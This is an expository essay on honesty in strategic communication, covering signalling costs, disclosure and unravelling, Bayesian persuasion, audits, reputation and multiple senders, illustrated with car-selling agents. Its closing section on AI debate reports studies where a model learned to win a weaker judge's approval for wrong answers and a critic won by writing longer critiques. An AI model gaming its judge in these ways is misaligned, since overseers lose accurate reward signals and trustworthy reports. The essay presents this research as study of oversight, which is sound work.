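In all these models, the cost of a lie depends on its distance from the truth. Many professionals instead have to justify their reports against a reference that outsiders don't see, such as an analyst's valuation model or an auditor's internal score. Bertomeu (2026), in *Private Languages*, calls this reference an anchor and assumes that a report costs more the further it is from the anchor. The anchor may be wrong about the quality.

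Bertomeu finds that even under weak enforcement, a small positive cost can bring such reports close to full revelation. Suppose quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the anchor equals quality plus an independent error with the same standard deviation. The sender knows both, has a bias of 0.12, and incurs a cost of c/2 times the squared distance between its report and the anchor.

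When c is 1, the report leaves about 28 per cent of the variation in quality unexplained. This falls to 1 per cent when c is 0.1 and to 0.01 per cent when c is 0.01. A loosely enforced anchor lets the sender correct the anchor's errors, which a strictly enforced one would force it to pass on. The sender corrects them because it wants the receiver's action to follow the true quality, but at a somewhat higher level. The sender also inflates its reports by a constant amount on average, which the receiver subtracts.

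At exactly zero cost, the model reverts to free messages and full revelation is impossible. The improvement also raises the sender's average reporting cost, from about 0.06 at c = 1 to 0.10 at c = 0.1 and 0.71 at c = 0.01. At c = 0.01, the average report is almost 12 standard deviations above the anchor. No real rating scale extends that far, and the near-full revelation depends on reports having no upper limit. With a ceiling, senders may again cluster at the top, as in Kartik's model.

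Bertomeu's general result also assumes that the receiver's response changes smoothly with the report, and that it approaches the fully informed response in a stable way as the cost shrinks. A sender and receiver could settle on an equilibrium without these properties. Even when the assumptions hold, both sides do better with free messages alone if the bias is small enough, because an anchored report at a given cost keeps some of the anchor's noise no matter how closely their interests agree.

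Many institutions combine free messages with costly ones. An analyst may give a "buy", "hold" or "sell" label, which is free, and add a price target, which the analyst has to defend against a model. If the analyst chooses the label before seeing the model's exact output, the label can indicate a broad range and the price target can refine it. In Bertomeu's worked case with a moderate bias, this combination is better for both sides than either message alone. With a very small bias, it is worse than labels alone because adding price targets forces the labels' ranges to widen.

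### When the cost is too low to stop every lie

Suppose the endurance run becomes easier, costing 2 for a good car and 6 for a poor one. Being believed is still worth 10, so the owner of a poor car would gain 4 by entering it. Full honesty is no longer an equilibrium, but the run can still carry some information.

Suppose that 25 of a hundred cars are good and 75 are poor. The buyer's agent has to accept or refuse each car at a fixed price. It gains 5 from a good car and loses 5 on a poor one, so without further information it refuses them all. In the partly honest equilibrium, all 25 good cars and 25 of the poor ones complete the run. Half of these cars are good, so the buyer's agent does equally well by accepting or refusing them, and it accepts 60 per cent. The owner of a poor car can then expect to receive 0.6 × 10 = 6 by entering, which equals the cost of the run, so the owner does equally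 well by staying out. Each owner of a good car gains 4 by entering.

Biologists and philosophers call this a hybrid equilibrium, because some senders separate and others pool. The earlier equilibrium with ten lies was also a hybrid. In that case, the price of an "excellent" car fell until lying was barely profitable, whereas here the chance of a sale falls.

In this example, the signal's cost doesn't affect how much information it carries. If the run cost a poor car's owner only 1, and a good car's owner nothing, half the cars that completed it would still be good. But the buyer's agent would accept only 10 per cent of them, because a higher acceptance rate would bring in more poor cars. At either cost, the agent gains nothing on average, since its gains on good cars equal its losses on poor ones. The owners of good cars benefit, because they would otherwise sell nothing.

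Partly honest signalling may also evolve more easily than handicap signalling. Kane and Zollman (2015) simulated evolution in the Sir Philip Sidney game, in which one animal may signal that it needs help and another decides whether to give up a resource for it. When both kinds of signalling were possible, the simulated populations were far more likely to evolve the partly honest kind. The simulations cover only one game, but they suggest that a natural signal may be low-cost and moderately reliable without ever having been fully honest.

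People can also learn to communicate partially when their interests differ. Rubin, Bruner and colleagues tested this in *Communication Without the Cooperative Principle* (2015), whose title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice's view that speakers and listeners normally work together to be understood. In their experiment, the signalling cost was too low to align the two sides' interests, and the theory predicted that signals would be partly informative. The published version, *Communication without common interest* (2020), reports that partial communication did develop.

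The comparison group in that experiment had fully aligned interests, which allowed completely informative signals. The results therefore show that communication can survive a conflict of interest, but not how much of the remaining honesty was due to the cost. Measuring that would require another group with the same conflict but costless signals, especially since Cai and Wang's students overcommunicated even when messages were free.

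## How can true statements still mislead?

A seller's agent that can't lie can still choose what to show. Suppose it holds an inspector's certificate stating the car's exact quality, which it can show or withhold but not alter. Economists call communication through this kind of evidence "disclosure". *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models it with a salesman who can report or conceal each fact about a product but can't misreport any, because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or because the law forbids false advertising.

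Milgrom proved that a buyer who considers the salesman's motives can learn everything that matters, even if the salesman would rather show the good facts and hide the bad ones. His argument was essentially the same one Sanford Grossman had used in 1980.

### How silence unravels

Suppose five cars have qualities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and every seller's agent holds a certificate. The buyer's agent knows all this but can't tell the cars apart. If nobody shows a certificate, the buyer's agent pays the average, 0.6, for each car.

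The agent for the best car then does better by showing its certificate and getting a price of 1. The other four cars have an average quality of 0.5, so that becomes the price of a car whose certificate isn't shown. The agent for the 0.8 car now shows its certificate too, and this price falls to 0.4. The agent for the 0.6 car follows, which lowers the price to 0.3, and then the agent for the 0.4 car, which lowers it to 0.2. Only the worst car's agent is left, and it gets 0.2 whether it shows its certificate or not. Economists call this process unravelling.

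Milgrom's proof doesn't depend on the number of cars. A seller's agent can always show the certificate, so in equilibrium no seller gets less than their car is worth. The buyer's agent sets prices that are right on average, so if one seller got more than their car was worth, another would have to get less. Since no seller gets less, every seller gets exactly what their car is worth.

Vague statements don't help the seller either. Milgrom's buyer assumes the worst that a report allows, so if a salesman says that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer concludes that the product only just meets it. The earlier certificate, which ruled out only the lowest of three grades, would not mislead a buyer's agent that was sceptical and knew that the seller held the full grade. The agent would assume the middle grade and pay the right price.

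When an agent can send any message, true or not, even a bias of 0.001 rules out full honesty. In a car sale with certificates, the buyer's agent still learns everything about the car's quality, even though the seller wants the highest price it can get, because the agent for a poor car can't produce a good car's certificate.

This result holds only if the buyer knows exactly what evidence the seller has. As Milgrom points out, the buyer can then in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Showing the evidence must also be free, and the buyer must draw the right conclusion from the seller's silence.

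### When the seller may have nothing to show

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as forecasts of annual earnings, whose release would move the share price without changing the earnings. In his model, a manager may have no information to release and can't prove that. Investors who hear nothing therefore can't tell a manager with bad news from one with no news.

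In the car trade, suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only half the sellers have a certificate. Whether a seller has one is unrelated to the car's quality. Let T be the price the buyer's agent pays when it sees no certificate. A seller's agent with a certificate shows it if the quality is above T and hides it if it is below T.

Of 1,000 sellers, 500 have no certificate, and their cars have an average quality of 0.5. Another 500T sellers are hiding a certificate, and their cars have an average quality of T/2. The average quality of all the cars without a visible certificate is therefore

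(500 × 0.5 + 500T × T/2) / (500 + 500T) = (0.5 + T²/2) / (1 + T)

In equilibrium, this average must equal the price T. Multiplying both sides by 1 + T gives 0.5 + T²/2 = T + T², or T² + 2T − 1 = 0. The positive solution is √2 − 1, or about 0.414, so the sellers hide every quality below that.

The buyers break even, so sellers who hide certificates gain at the expense of sellers who have none. About 207 sellers hide certificates for cars worth 0.207 on average and receive 0.414 for each car. The 500 sellers without certificates also receive 0.414 for each car, but their cars are worth 0.5 on average.

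More suspicion wouldn't help, because the buyer's agent is already as sceptical as the facts justify. If sellers hid only qualities below 0.2, the average quality of silent sellers' cars would be 0.433, and if they hid everything below 0.6, it would be 0.425, both higher than in equilibrium. In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith credits Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer with the general result that no other pattern of disclosure would make silence look worse than the equilibrium does.

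A small doubt about whether the evidence exists is enough to stop the unravelling. If a share p of sellers has no certificate, the same calculation gives a threshold of √p/(1 + √p), below which the other sellers hide their quality. This threshold is 0.09 when one seller in a hundred has no certificate and 0.24 when one in ten has none. It rises with p but stays below the average quality of 0.5, because the silent group mixes average cars with below-average ones.

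A dealer known for good cars has no more reason to disclose their quality than any other dealer. Buyers already expect more from a good dealer, so they also pay more when it discloses nothing. Smith shows that if quality is normally distributed, the share of sellers who disclose does not depend on the average quality or the spread.

Smith considers Dye's model a good fit for drug companies, whose trials produce results at times investors can't predict. It fits earnings forecasts less well, since a firm nearly always knows something about its own earnings. Managers also volunteer bad news more often than these models can explain. They may fear being sued for staying silent, or want a reputation for openness.

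### When showing evidence costs something

Unravelling is also incomplete if disclosure costs money. Suppose every seller has a certificate but must pay a fee of 0.1 to have it authenticated. A seller with a car of quality T gets T − 0.1 by showing the certificate. If everyone with a worse car stays silent, the price after silence is T/2. These amounts are equal when T is 0.2, so sellers with cars below 0.2 stay silent and the buyer's agent pays 0.1 for their cars. In general, the threshold is twice the fee, and if the fee is 0.5 or more, nobody discloses.

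As a group, the sellers would be better off if they could all commit to staying silent. Prices average 0.5 with or without disclosure, but four sellers in five pay the fee, which costs the group an average of 0.08 per car. An agreement to stay silent would not last without enforcement, because the owner of a car of quality 0.9 would rather pay 0.1 and sell for 0.9 than sell for 0.5.

When disclosing information hurts a company, it is often because rivals learn from it. Smith cites evidence that managers on conference calls sometimes refuse to answer questions about amounts, places and times because the answers would help competitors. Very good news may also attract new competitors to a market. Alfred Wagenhofer modelled this problem in 1990 and found equilibria in which a firm discloses only moderate news, so its silence may mean the news is either bad or excellent.

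### What people infer from silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory in a simple laboratory game. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld, at least without repeated feedback.

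So the senders had good reason to hide bad news. Suppose every seller can get a free certificate of quality, and the buyer's agent knows that silence is a bad sign but moves its estimate only halfway from 0.5 to the correct one. If sellers hide every quality below T, the correct estimate is T/2, and the agent pays the midpoint of 0.5 and T/2. Sellers gain by hiding any quality below that price, so T equals the price, which happens when T is 1/3. The agent then pays 0.33 for cars worth 0.17 on average. An agent that ignored silence would pay 0.5 for cars worth 0.25 on average.

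Here, as in Dye's market, sellers show good certificates and hide bad ones, so the two markets look much alike from the outside. But the buyers lose here, whereas in Dye's market they break even and the honest sellers without evidence lose. A high rate of concealment therefore isn't enough to show that receivers are naive.

Real products have more than one attribute, so partial disclosure can also be revealing. If a seller's agent shows a good report on the brakes but none on the engine, the agent evidently has access to an inspector, which makes the missing report more suspicious. In the experiment in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders disclosed more unfavourable information when they had two attributes to report instead of one, because they expected receivers to be more sceptical about a missing attribute, particularly after seeing the other. But the receivers did not become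 more sceptical.

### Choosing the investigation in advance

A sender can also influence what evidence exists. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) study a sender that commits in advance to what it will investigate and to reporting whatever it finds. Their main example is a prosecutor trying to persuade a judge.

Suppose 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and considers a wrongful conviction as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so the judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50 per cent. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, and decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witnesses, but must by law report the results in full.

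Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always finds the truth, the judge convicts the 30 guilty defendants. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and clears the other 40. Half of the 60 incriminated defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. The judge knows that 70 per cent of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, but still convicts 60 per cent.

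The judge is right about the 30 guilty defendants and the 40 innocent ones who go free, or 70 per cent of all defendants. Acquitting everyone would have been right just as often.

The investigation gets the most convictions by giving the judge just enough evidence to convict. If it incriminated only 20 innocent defendants, an incriminated defendant would be 60 per cent likely to be guilty, but the prosecutor would get only 50 convictions. If it incriminated 31, the probability would fall to 49 per cent and the judge would acquit everyone. It also never clears a guilty defendant, because that would lose a possible conviction.

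The only limit Bayes' rule sets on the prosecutor is that the judge's beliefs after the investigation must average out to the belief before it. Here, the judge's belief in guilt is 0 for 40 per cent of defendants and 0.5 for the other 60 per cent, which averages 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the prosecutor can produce any set of beliefs with the right average by choosing a suitable investigation.

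The prosecutor gains from this because the verdict changes abruptly at 50 per cent. A seller whose price rises in proportion to the buyer's estimate gains nothing, because the estimates average out to the same number however much the inspection reveals. But a seller can gain if the buyer's agent must accept or refuse a fixed price. Suppose 30 of 100 cars have quality 0.8, the rest have quality 0.2, and the price is 0.5. The buyer's agent accepts a car if it has at least a 50 per cent chance of being good. If the seller's agent commits to an inspection that passes every good car and 30 of the poor ones, it sells 60 cars instead of none.

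A more demanding judge would get a better investigation. If the judge convicted only at a probability of 90 per cent, the prosecutor could incriminate only 3.3 innocent defendants along with the 30 guilty ones, and the judge would be right about 97 per cent of the time. But the judge would have to keep to this standard even when convicting at a lower probability would be the better verdict, just as a buyer's agent that commits to underusing a score must resist using the better estimate. The example also illustrates a more general finding, that bringing preferences closer together can reduce what the judge learns. Moving the judge's standard from 90 to 50 per cent brings the judge's preferences closer to the prosecutor's, yet the judge learns less. With free messages, by contrast, closer interests usually allow more communication.

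### What the commitment does

The prosecutor can sway the judge only by giving up the chance to lie. If the prosecutor saw the results in private and could claim anything about them, the claims would be cheap talk, and the judge would ignore them and acquit everyone.

Frechette (2017) describes an experiment that varies how binding such a commitment is. The sender chooses a reporting rule, which the receiver sees. The sender then learns the colour of a ball and may secretly revise the rule. The message still follows the original rule with a known probability. If this probability is 1 and nobody can check the messages, the game is the same as the prosecutor's. If it is 0, the game is cheap talk when messages can't be checked and disclosure when they can.

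Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcome would be the same if the prosecutor had not committed to reporting the results and could withhold them, as long as the judge knows which investigation took place and nobody can forge its results. The unravelling argument then applies, because the judge treats a missing result as a bad one for the prosecutor.

Several institutions come close to this kind of commitment. In the United States, the Supreme Court's ruling in *Brady v. Maryland* requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. A school that awards only coarse grades commits to giving employers less precise information about its students, and a software company that offers a limited trial version decides in advance what customers can find out. Even where the sender can't commit, the model gives an upper limit on what the sender can gain from any form of communication.

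### Why an informed judge can't lose on average

The judge can always ignore the report and acquit, so an informed judge convicts only when conviction is at least as likely to be right as acquittal. On average, then, the investigation can't make the judge's verdicts worse. It doesn't improve them either, because whenever the judge convicts, the prosecutor has left the judge indifferent between conviction and acquittal. But the investigation harms the 30 innocent people whom the judge convicts, who would have gone free without it.

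The theory also assumes that decision-makers understand how the information is generated and respond to it by Bayes' rule (Kamenica 2019). The table shows what can happen to the judge if these assumptions fail.

| Situation | Convictions per 100 | Right verdicts | Right verdicts if the judge acquits everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge knows the rule and the share of guilty defendants | 60 | 70 | 70 |
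| Only 10 defendants are guilty, but the judge believes 30 are | 49 | 61 | 90 |
| The prosecutor secretly repeats the test up to three times | 87 | 43 | 70 |
| The judge takes every incriminating report as proof | 100 | 30 | 70 |

In the second row, the judge starts from the wrong prior. The investigation incriminates the 10 guilty defendants and three sevenths of the 90 innocent ones, so only about one in five convicted defendants is guilty. Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* studies senders and receivers whose priors differ.

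In the third row, the judge is wrong about the reporting rule. A single test clears an innocent defendant four times in seven. If its errors are independent, three tests all clear that defendant less than one time in five. A prosecutor who runs the test up to three times and reports only an incriminating result can therefore get 57 of the 70 innocent defendants convicted. A judge who knew about the repetition would put the probability of guilt at 34 per cent and acquit.

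In the last row, the judge is naive. The prosecutor can order an investigation that incriminates everyone, and the judge convicts them all.

### When the receiver doesn't know how the evidence was selected

A seller's agent can repeat checks and hide the repetition, as the prosecutor did, without making a false report. Suppose again that half the cars are good (0.8) and half are poor (0.2). Each check by an inspector has an 80% chance of a favourable result for a good car and a 40% chance for a poor one, independent of other checks. The seller's agent shows the buyer's agent three favourable reports.

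If the inspector made only three checks, three good reports are strong evidence that the car is good. They are eight times as likely for a good car (0.8³ = 0.512) as for a poor one (0.4³ = 0.064), so the chance that the car is good rises from 50 to 89 per cent, and the buyer's agent should pay 0.73.

But if the inspector made ten checks and the agent picked which three to report, the same reports mean little. Nearly every good car has at least three good results out of ten, but so do 83 per cent of the poor ones. The chance that the car is good is only 55 per cent, and the right price is 0.53. If the agent had twenty checks to choose from, the reports would be almost useless.

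In a model in Milgrom's article, a salesman has N facts and the buyer can take in only k of them. In one equilibrium, the salesman always reports the k most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. This selection doesn't fool the buyer, but only because the buyer knows N.

A buyer's agent that doesn't know N, the number of checks a seller had, must average over the possibilities. If three checks and ten checks are equally common, three favourable reports imply a 63 per cent chance that the car is good and a price of 0.58. A seller that had only three checks, all favourable, then receives 0.15 less than its evidence justifies, while one that picked its three reports from ten receives 0.05 more. If the buyer's agent wrongly assumes that every seller had only three checks, it pays 0.73 for every car with three favourable reports and loses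 an average of 0.2 on each one whose seller had ten.

In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) tested a model in which the sender picks verifiable evidence from a larger pool. They designed the experiment to separate the effect of selecting evidence from the effect of concealing it, and the results confirmed the theory's main qualitative predictions.

Knowing the size of the pool therefore helps a receiver a good deal, even if it never sees the rest of the evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that major biomedical journals consider a randomised trial only if its researchers entered it in a public registry before enrolling anyone. A reader can then look up the trials whose results never appeared. In the car trade, the inspector's appointment book would similarly show the buyer's agent whether the seller had paid for three checks or ten.

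## Can checking, reputation or a second source keep a sender honest?

It takes time to check a seller's claims, for example by reading an inspector's appointment book. A buyer's agent will therefore usually check only some of them and rely on the risk of getting caught to deter the seller from lying in the others.

### How often to check

Suppose a lie gains the seller g if it succeeds. The buyer's agent detects it with probability q, in which case the seller gains nothing and loses F. On average, lying brings in (1 − q)g and costs qF, so honesty pays when

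qF ≥ (1 − q)g

For example, a buyer's agent might pay 0.7 for every car that the seller calls good and 0.2 for every other car. Good cars are worth 0.8 and poor ones 0.2. A seller who passes off a poor car as good then gains 0.5. If the marketplace fines liars 1.5, sellers have no reason to lie when the buyer's agent checks at least one in four of the cars they call good. With a fine of 4.5, checking one in ten is enough. A fine deters lying only if someone checks, whereas the lying costs in Kartik's model fall on the seller even if nobody notices the lie.

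### Why honest sellers discourage checking

Now suppose each check costs the buyer's agent 0.02. A check that exposes a lie saves 0.5, because the agent pays 0.2 for the car instead of 0.7. But if checking makes every seller honest, the checks expose nothing, and the agent does better to stop. Sellers then go back to lying, which makes checking worthwhile again.

In equilibrium, some sellers lie and the agent checks one in four of the cars called good. At that rate, owners of poor cars do equally well by lying or telling the truth. Of the cars called good, 4 per cent are poor, so a check saves 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02 on average, which is what it costs.

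A larger fine doesn't reduce lying in this equilibrium. If the fine rises from 1.5 to 4.5, the agent checks one car in ten instead of one in four, but 4 per cent of the cars called good are still poor. That share depends only on what a check costs and what it saves, so halving the cost would halve the share.

The agent could instead commit to checking slightly more than one car in four, whatever it expects to find. No seller would then lie. The agent would gain about 0.095 per car called good, compared with 0.076 in the equilibrium without commitment. Keeping to this plan is hard, as with the committed pricing rule in Frankel and Kartik's model, because each check looks like a waste of money. The agent could pay an outside auditor in advance for a fixed number of checks, or let a public lottery pick the cars. The lottery has to be unpredictable, since a seller who knew which cars it would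 pick could lie about the others.

### Reputation

A seller that expects to come back also has future sales to lose. Let v be the value to the seller of being trusted in each period, and let δ (delta) be the weight it puts on the next period compared with this one. If a lie gains g today but ends all trust from the next period on, it costs the seller δv + δ²v + δ³v and so on, which adds up to δv/(1 − δ). Honesty therefore pays when

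g ≤ δv/(1 − δ)

With g = 5 and v = 1, δ must be at least 5/6. One can also read δ as the chance of another sale. A chance of 5/6 after each sale means five more sales on average, and their total value of 5 equals the gain from the lie. If buyers discover only half of all lies, the seller must expect at least ten more sales to stay honest, so δ must be at least 10/11.

Reputation works badly when everyone knows which sale will be the last. The seller has nothing to lose by cheating on that sale, so buyers won't trust it then. The seller therefore has nothing to lose by cheating on the sale before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier sale. Kreps (1990), in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*, showed how a reputation can outlast a firm's owner if the firm's name can pass to a new one. An owner about to retire who can sell the good name still has a reason to protect it.

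### Building trust in order to spend it

The condition above assumes that every lie gains the sender the same amount. When the stakes vary, a sender may tell the truth about small matters until a large lie becomes possible. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a receiver that is unsure of the sender's motives and can judge them only by the sender's actions. A sender becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. This can support long relationships without binding contracts, but the sender sometimes benefits from using its reputation to deceive.

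For example, suppose a hundred dealers each sell the buyer's agent one car and then bid for a large order. Some dealers are always honest, and the rest are opportunists who cheat when they gain from it. A dealer gains 1 by cheating on the single car and 20 by cheating on the large order. The agent discovers any cheating after each deal and never buys from that dealer again. Placing large orders benefits the agent only if at least half the dealers who get them are honest.

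If 60 of the 100 dealers are honest, all 40 opportunists sell the single car honestly and then cheat on the large order. Every dealer therefore has a clean record after the first sale, so the agent can't use it to identify the opportunists. The agent still places the large orders because 60 per cent are honest.

If only 40 are honest, the opportunists can't all wait, because the agent would place no large orders. They can't all cheat on the single car either, because a clean record would prove honesty and waiting would be more profitable. In equilibrium, 20 cheat immediately and 40 wait, so half of the 80 dealers with clean records are honest. The agent gives a large order to one in twenty of these 80, which makes waiting worth 20/20 = 1, the same as cheating immediately. The honest dealers lose most of their large orders because the agent can't distinguish them from the opportunists who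 wait.

A record of honest dealing is therefore good evidence only about deals where lying is similarly tempting. The buyer's agent can protect itself by splitting a large order into smaller ones, so that the dealer can't gain more from a single lie than its future business is worth.

### New names and copies

A dealer that can start again under a new name can escape a bad reputation. If buyers trust newcomers as much as established dealers, the dealer loses nothing by changing names, so reputation doesn't deter it from lying. Buyers can restore the deterrent by withholding trust from newcomers for a time. With g = 5, v = 1 and δ = 0.9, the wait has to last eight periods, and honest newcomers have to wait too. A deposit of 6 that a dealer forfeits when a lie is discovered would also deter lying, without the wait.

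The problem is worse with software agents. An operator can open a thousand accounts cheaply and use some of them to recommend the others. An update can change an agent's behaviour without changing its name, so buyers may see the record of a program that no longer runs.

Copying can also help buyers, because copies of one program tend to behave alike, so a lie by one is evidence about the rest. If a thousand copies trade under one name and buyers abandon all of them after a single lie, the operator gains 5 from one copy's lie but loses a thousand streams of future business. But the operator could have all the copies lie on the same day, before any buyer finds out. The gain and the loss are then both a thousand times a single dealer's, so the operator faces the same choice as that dealer.

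### Two senders who know the same thing

If a buyer's agent can ask a second source, it may not need to wait for a lie to come to light. Suppose the dealer's agent and a broker both know a car's quality, and both want a price 0.12 above it. They report at the same time, and the buyer's agent pays the lower claim. If both tell the truth, neither gains by lying alone, because a higher claim changes nothing and a lower one reduces a price that is already too low for both. Free messages can therefore fully reveal the car's quality, even though neither agent would be fully honest on its own.

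But the two agents could agree to add 0.12 to every claim. Both would then get exactly the price they want, and neither would have a reason to break the agreement.

Senders who want opposite things find it harder to collude. Suppose the second agent works for a rival dealer and wants the price to be 0.12 below the car's quality. Any joint lie that raises the price helps the seller and hurts the rival. If each side's loss is the square of its distance from its ideal price, as before, the rival always loses more than the seller gains, so the seller's gain can't cover the bribe the rival would need. A bribe could work if the seller's bias were much larger than the rival's.

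With opposed senders, the buyer's agent can't tell which one is lying when they disagree. Suppose the seller's agent claims the car's quality is 0.6 and the rival's agent claims 0.5. Paying 0.6 would reward the seller's agent if it had exaggerated, and paying 0.5 would reward the rival's agent if it had understated the quality. A price of 0.36 rewards neither lie. If the true quality is 0.5, that price is 0.26 below the seller's agent's ideal, compared with 0.12 below if it had been honest. If the true quality is 0.6, the price is 0.12 from the rival's agent's ideal, no closer than if it had been honest.

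This threat keeps both agents honest in theory, but it requires the buyer's agent to conclude that a car is worth 0.36 when nobody has said so. It also fails if the agents make honest mistakes, because sincere estimates of 0.5 and 0.6 would lead to the same price of 0.36, which is below both. If both biases are above 1/4, for some pairs of claims no price between 0 and 1 deters both agents. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008) studied how such limits on the range of possible values affect full revelation in general.

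### Speaking in turn

If the senders speak one after the other, the second can adjust its message to the first. A broker that hears the dealer's agent claim 0.62 for a car of quality 0.5 will repeat 0.62, because it wants the same price. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, prove that consulting two experts in turn never leads to full revelation. The decision-maker gains nothing from the second expert when both are biased in the same direction, but always benefits from consulting both when their biases are opposed. With opposed biases, allowing a rebuttal can make full revelation possible.

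An opposed expert helps because some of its objections are credible. Suppose the seller's agent truthfully claims 0.6. The rival's agent, whose ideal price is 0.48, would prefer any price between 0.36 and 0.6 to 0.6 itself, so the buyer's agent can't trust an objection in that range. But the rival's agent would not falsely claim less than 0.36, because it would like a price that low even less than 0.6. The buyer's agent can therefore act on objections that are at least 0.24 below the seller's claim. For cars advertised at less than 0.24, no such objection is possible, so the seller's agent has room to exaggerate.

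### When the decision has several parts

When there is more than one thing to decide, two senders can reveal everything even if their biases are very large. Suppose a buyer's agent must set separate budgets for a car's engine repairs and bodywork. A mechanic and a body shop both know what each job needs, but the mechanic wants too much spent on the engine and the body shop wants too much spent on the bodywork. The agent can ask the mechanic about the bodywork and the body shop about the engine, because neither gains by lying about the job in which it has no stake.

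In *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Battaglini (2002) proves that this generally works in problems with several dimensions, even when the biases don't fall on separate jobs. If the mechanic wants too much spent on both, the agent can let the mechanic influence only the mix of spending on which the two of them agree. An earlier version of the paper gives a sufficient condition for squared losses and simultaneous reports. With two jobs, the condition is that the biases don't lie along the same line. If the mechanic and the body shop both want the same excess on each job, asking both in this way doesn't help.

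The result is less secure when budgets are limited or the agent doesn't know the senders' biases. Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, study both complications together. They prove that whenever full revelation is possible, it is also possible with only small punishments for small disagreements. This answers part of the objection to the price of 0.36, since an honest mistake would no longer be punished so heavily.

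Competing parties also reveal less when reporting is costly. In *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs*, rival parties choose which facts to disclose and typically never reveal everything, because they weigh the cost of reporting against its effect on the decision. Barring one party from reporting can then improve the outcome.

Even honest sources can repeat each other's mistakes. Suppose half of all cars are good and two inspectors are each right 90 per cent of the time. If they work independently and both call a car good, the chance that it is good is about 99 per cent. If both copied the same service record, the chance is 90 per cent, the same as with one inspector.

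### AI debate

In AI debate, two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers to a question before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers often compare it with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer unopposed.

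Results up to 2024 were mixed. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments in which judges were more accurate under debate than under consultancy when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that debate did best when the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see. Its advantage shrank when the judge could read the text too, so some of the benefit probably came from finding evidence rather than testing arguments.

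Elasky and colleagues therefore used programming and logic problems that the judge could see in full. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Compared with consultancy, the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models and made no clear difference in the other two. Critics helped only when they were better than the judge at telling right from wrong solutions and the judge checked their claims instead of just summarising them. With five pairings, it's hard to separate the effect of these conditions from that of the models' general ability.

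Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, although in Krishna and Morgan's theory rebuttal can lead to full revelation. The settings differ, because these critics were free to agree and had no fixed bias to overcome.

Debate can also make it harder for a model to fool a judge whose verdicts serve as its training reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a model learned to solve mathematics problems while a weaker model judged its answers. Without a critic, the model learned to win the judge's approval for wrong answers, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent before falling. With a critic that received more reward when the judge rejected the answer, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and held up much longer. A model trained on the correct answers themselves reached 77.3 per cent.

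The critic also needed a word limit. In early runs without one, its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also left the critic less room to explain real errors.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that human judges became more accurate after watching a debate. They chose ten scientific and technological topics and recruited people so that about half began with a false belief about their topic. After a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, the share of correct answers rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a single consultant, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, not a significant change. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, but it also finished nearly nine points ahead. When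 the researchers combined people's answers into group votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

Results for AI judges varied by model. Among those given no prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent but cut that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72 to 48 per cent.

Adding more judges didn't help if they were copies of one model. In panels of seven identical judges, minority judges with the right answer gave it up during discussion 16.5 per cent of the time, while those with the wrong answer corrected it only 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels that mixed different models, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 per cent. Discussion raised the accuracy of the mixed panels from 58 to 64 per cent, but the identical panels did not improve. These results are evidence against the idea that the truth has a natural advantage in any exchange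 of arguments. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) gives some support for that idea, but its experiment used subjective questions, so it couldn't test whether the more persuasive side was right.

### Paying for reports that nobody can check

Sometimes nobody can check a report and no rival has a reason to challenge it. Peer prediction deals with this by paying each reporter according to how well its report predicts another reporter's.

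Suppose half of all cars are good, and each inspector independently forms the right impression of a car 80 per cent of the time. An inspector who thinks a car is good should expect another inspector to agree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Before anyone reports, the probability that the other inspector will say "good" is 0.5. One can score a report by taking the natural logarithm of the probability it implies for the other inspector's actual report, then subtracting the logarithm of the probability that report had beforehand. If the other inspectors are honest, an inspector who thinks the car is good scores 0.07 on average for saying so and −0.21 for saying "poor".

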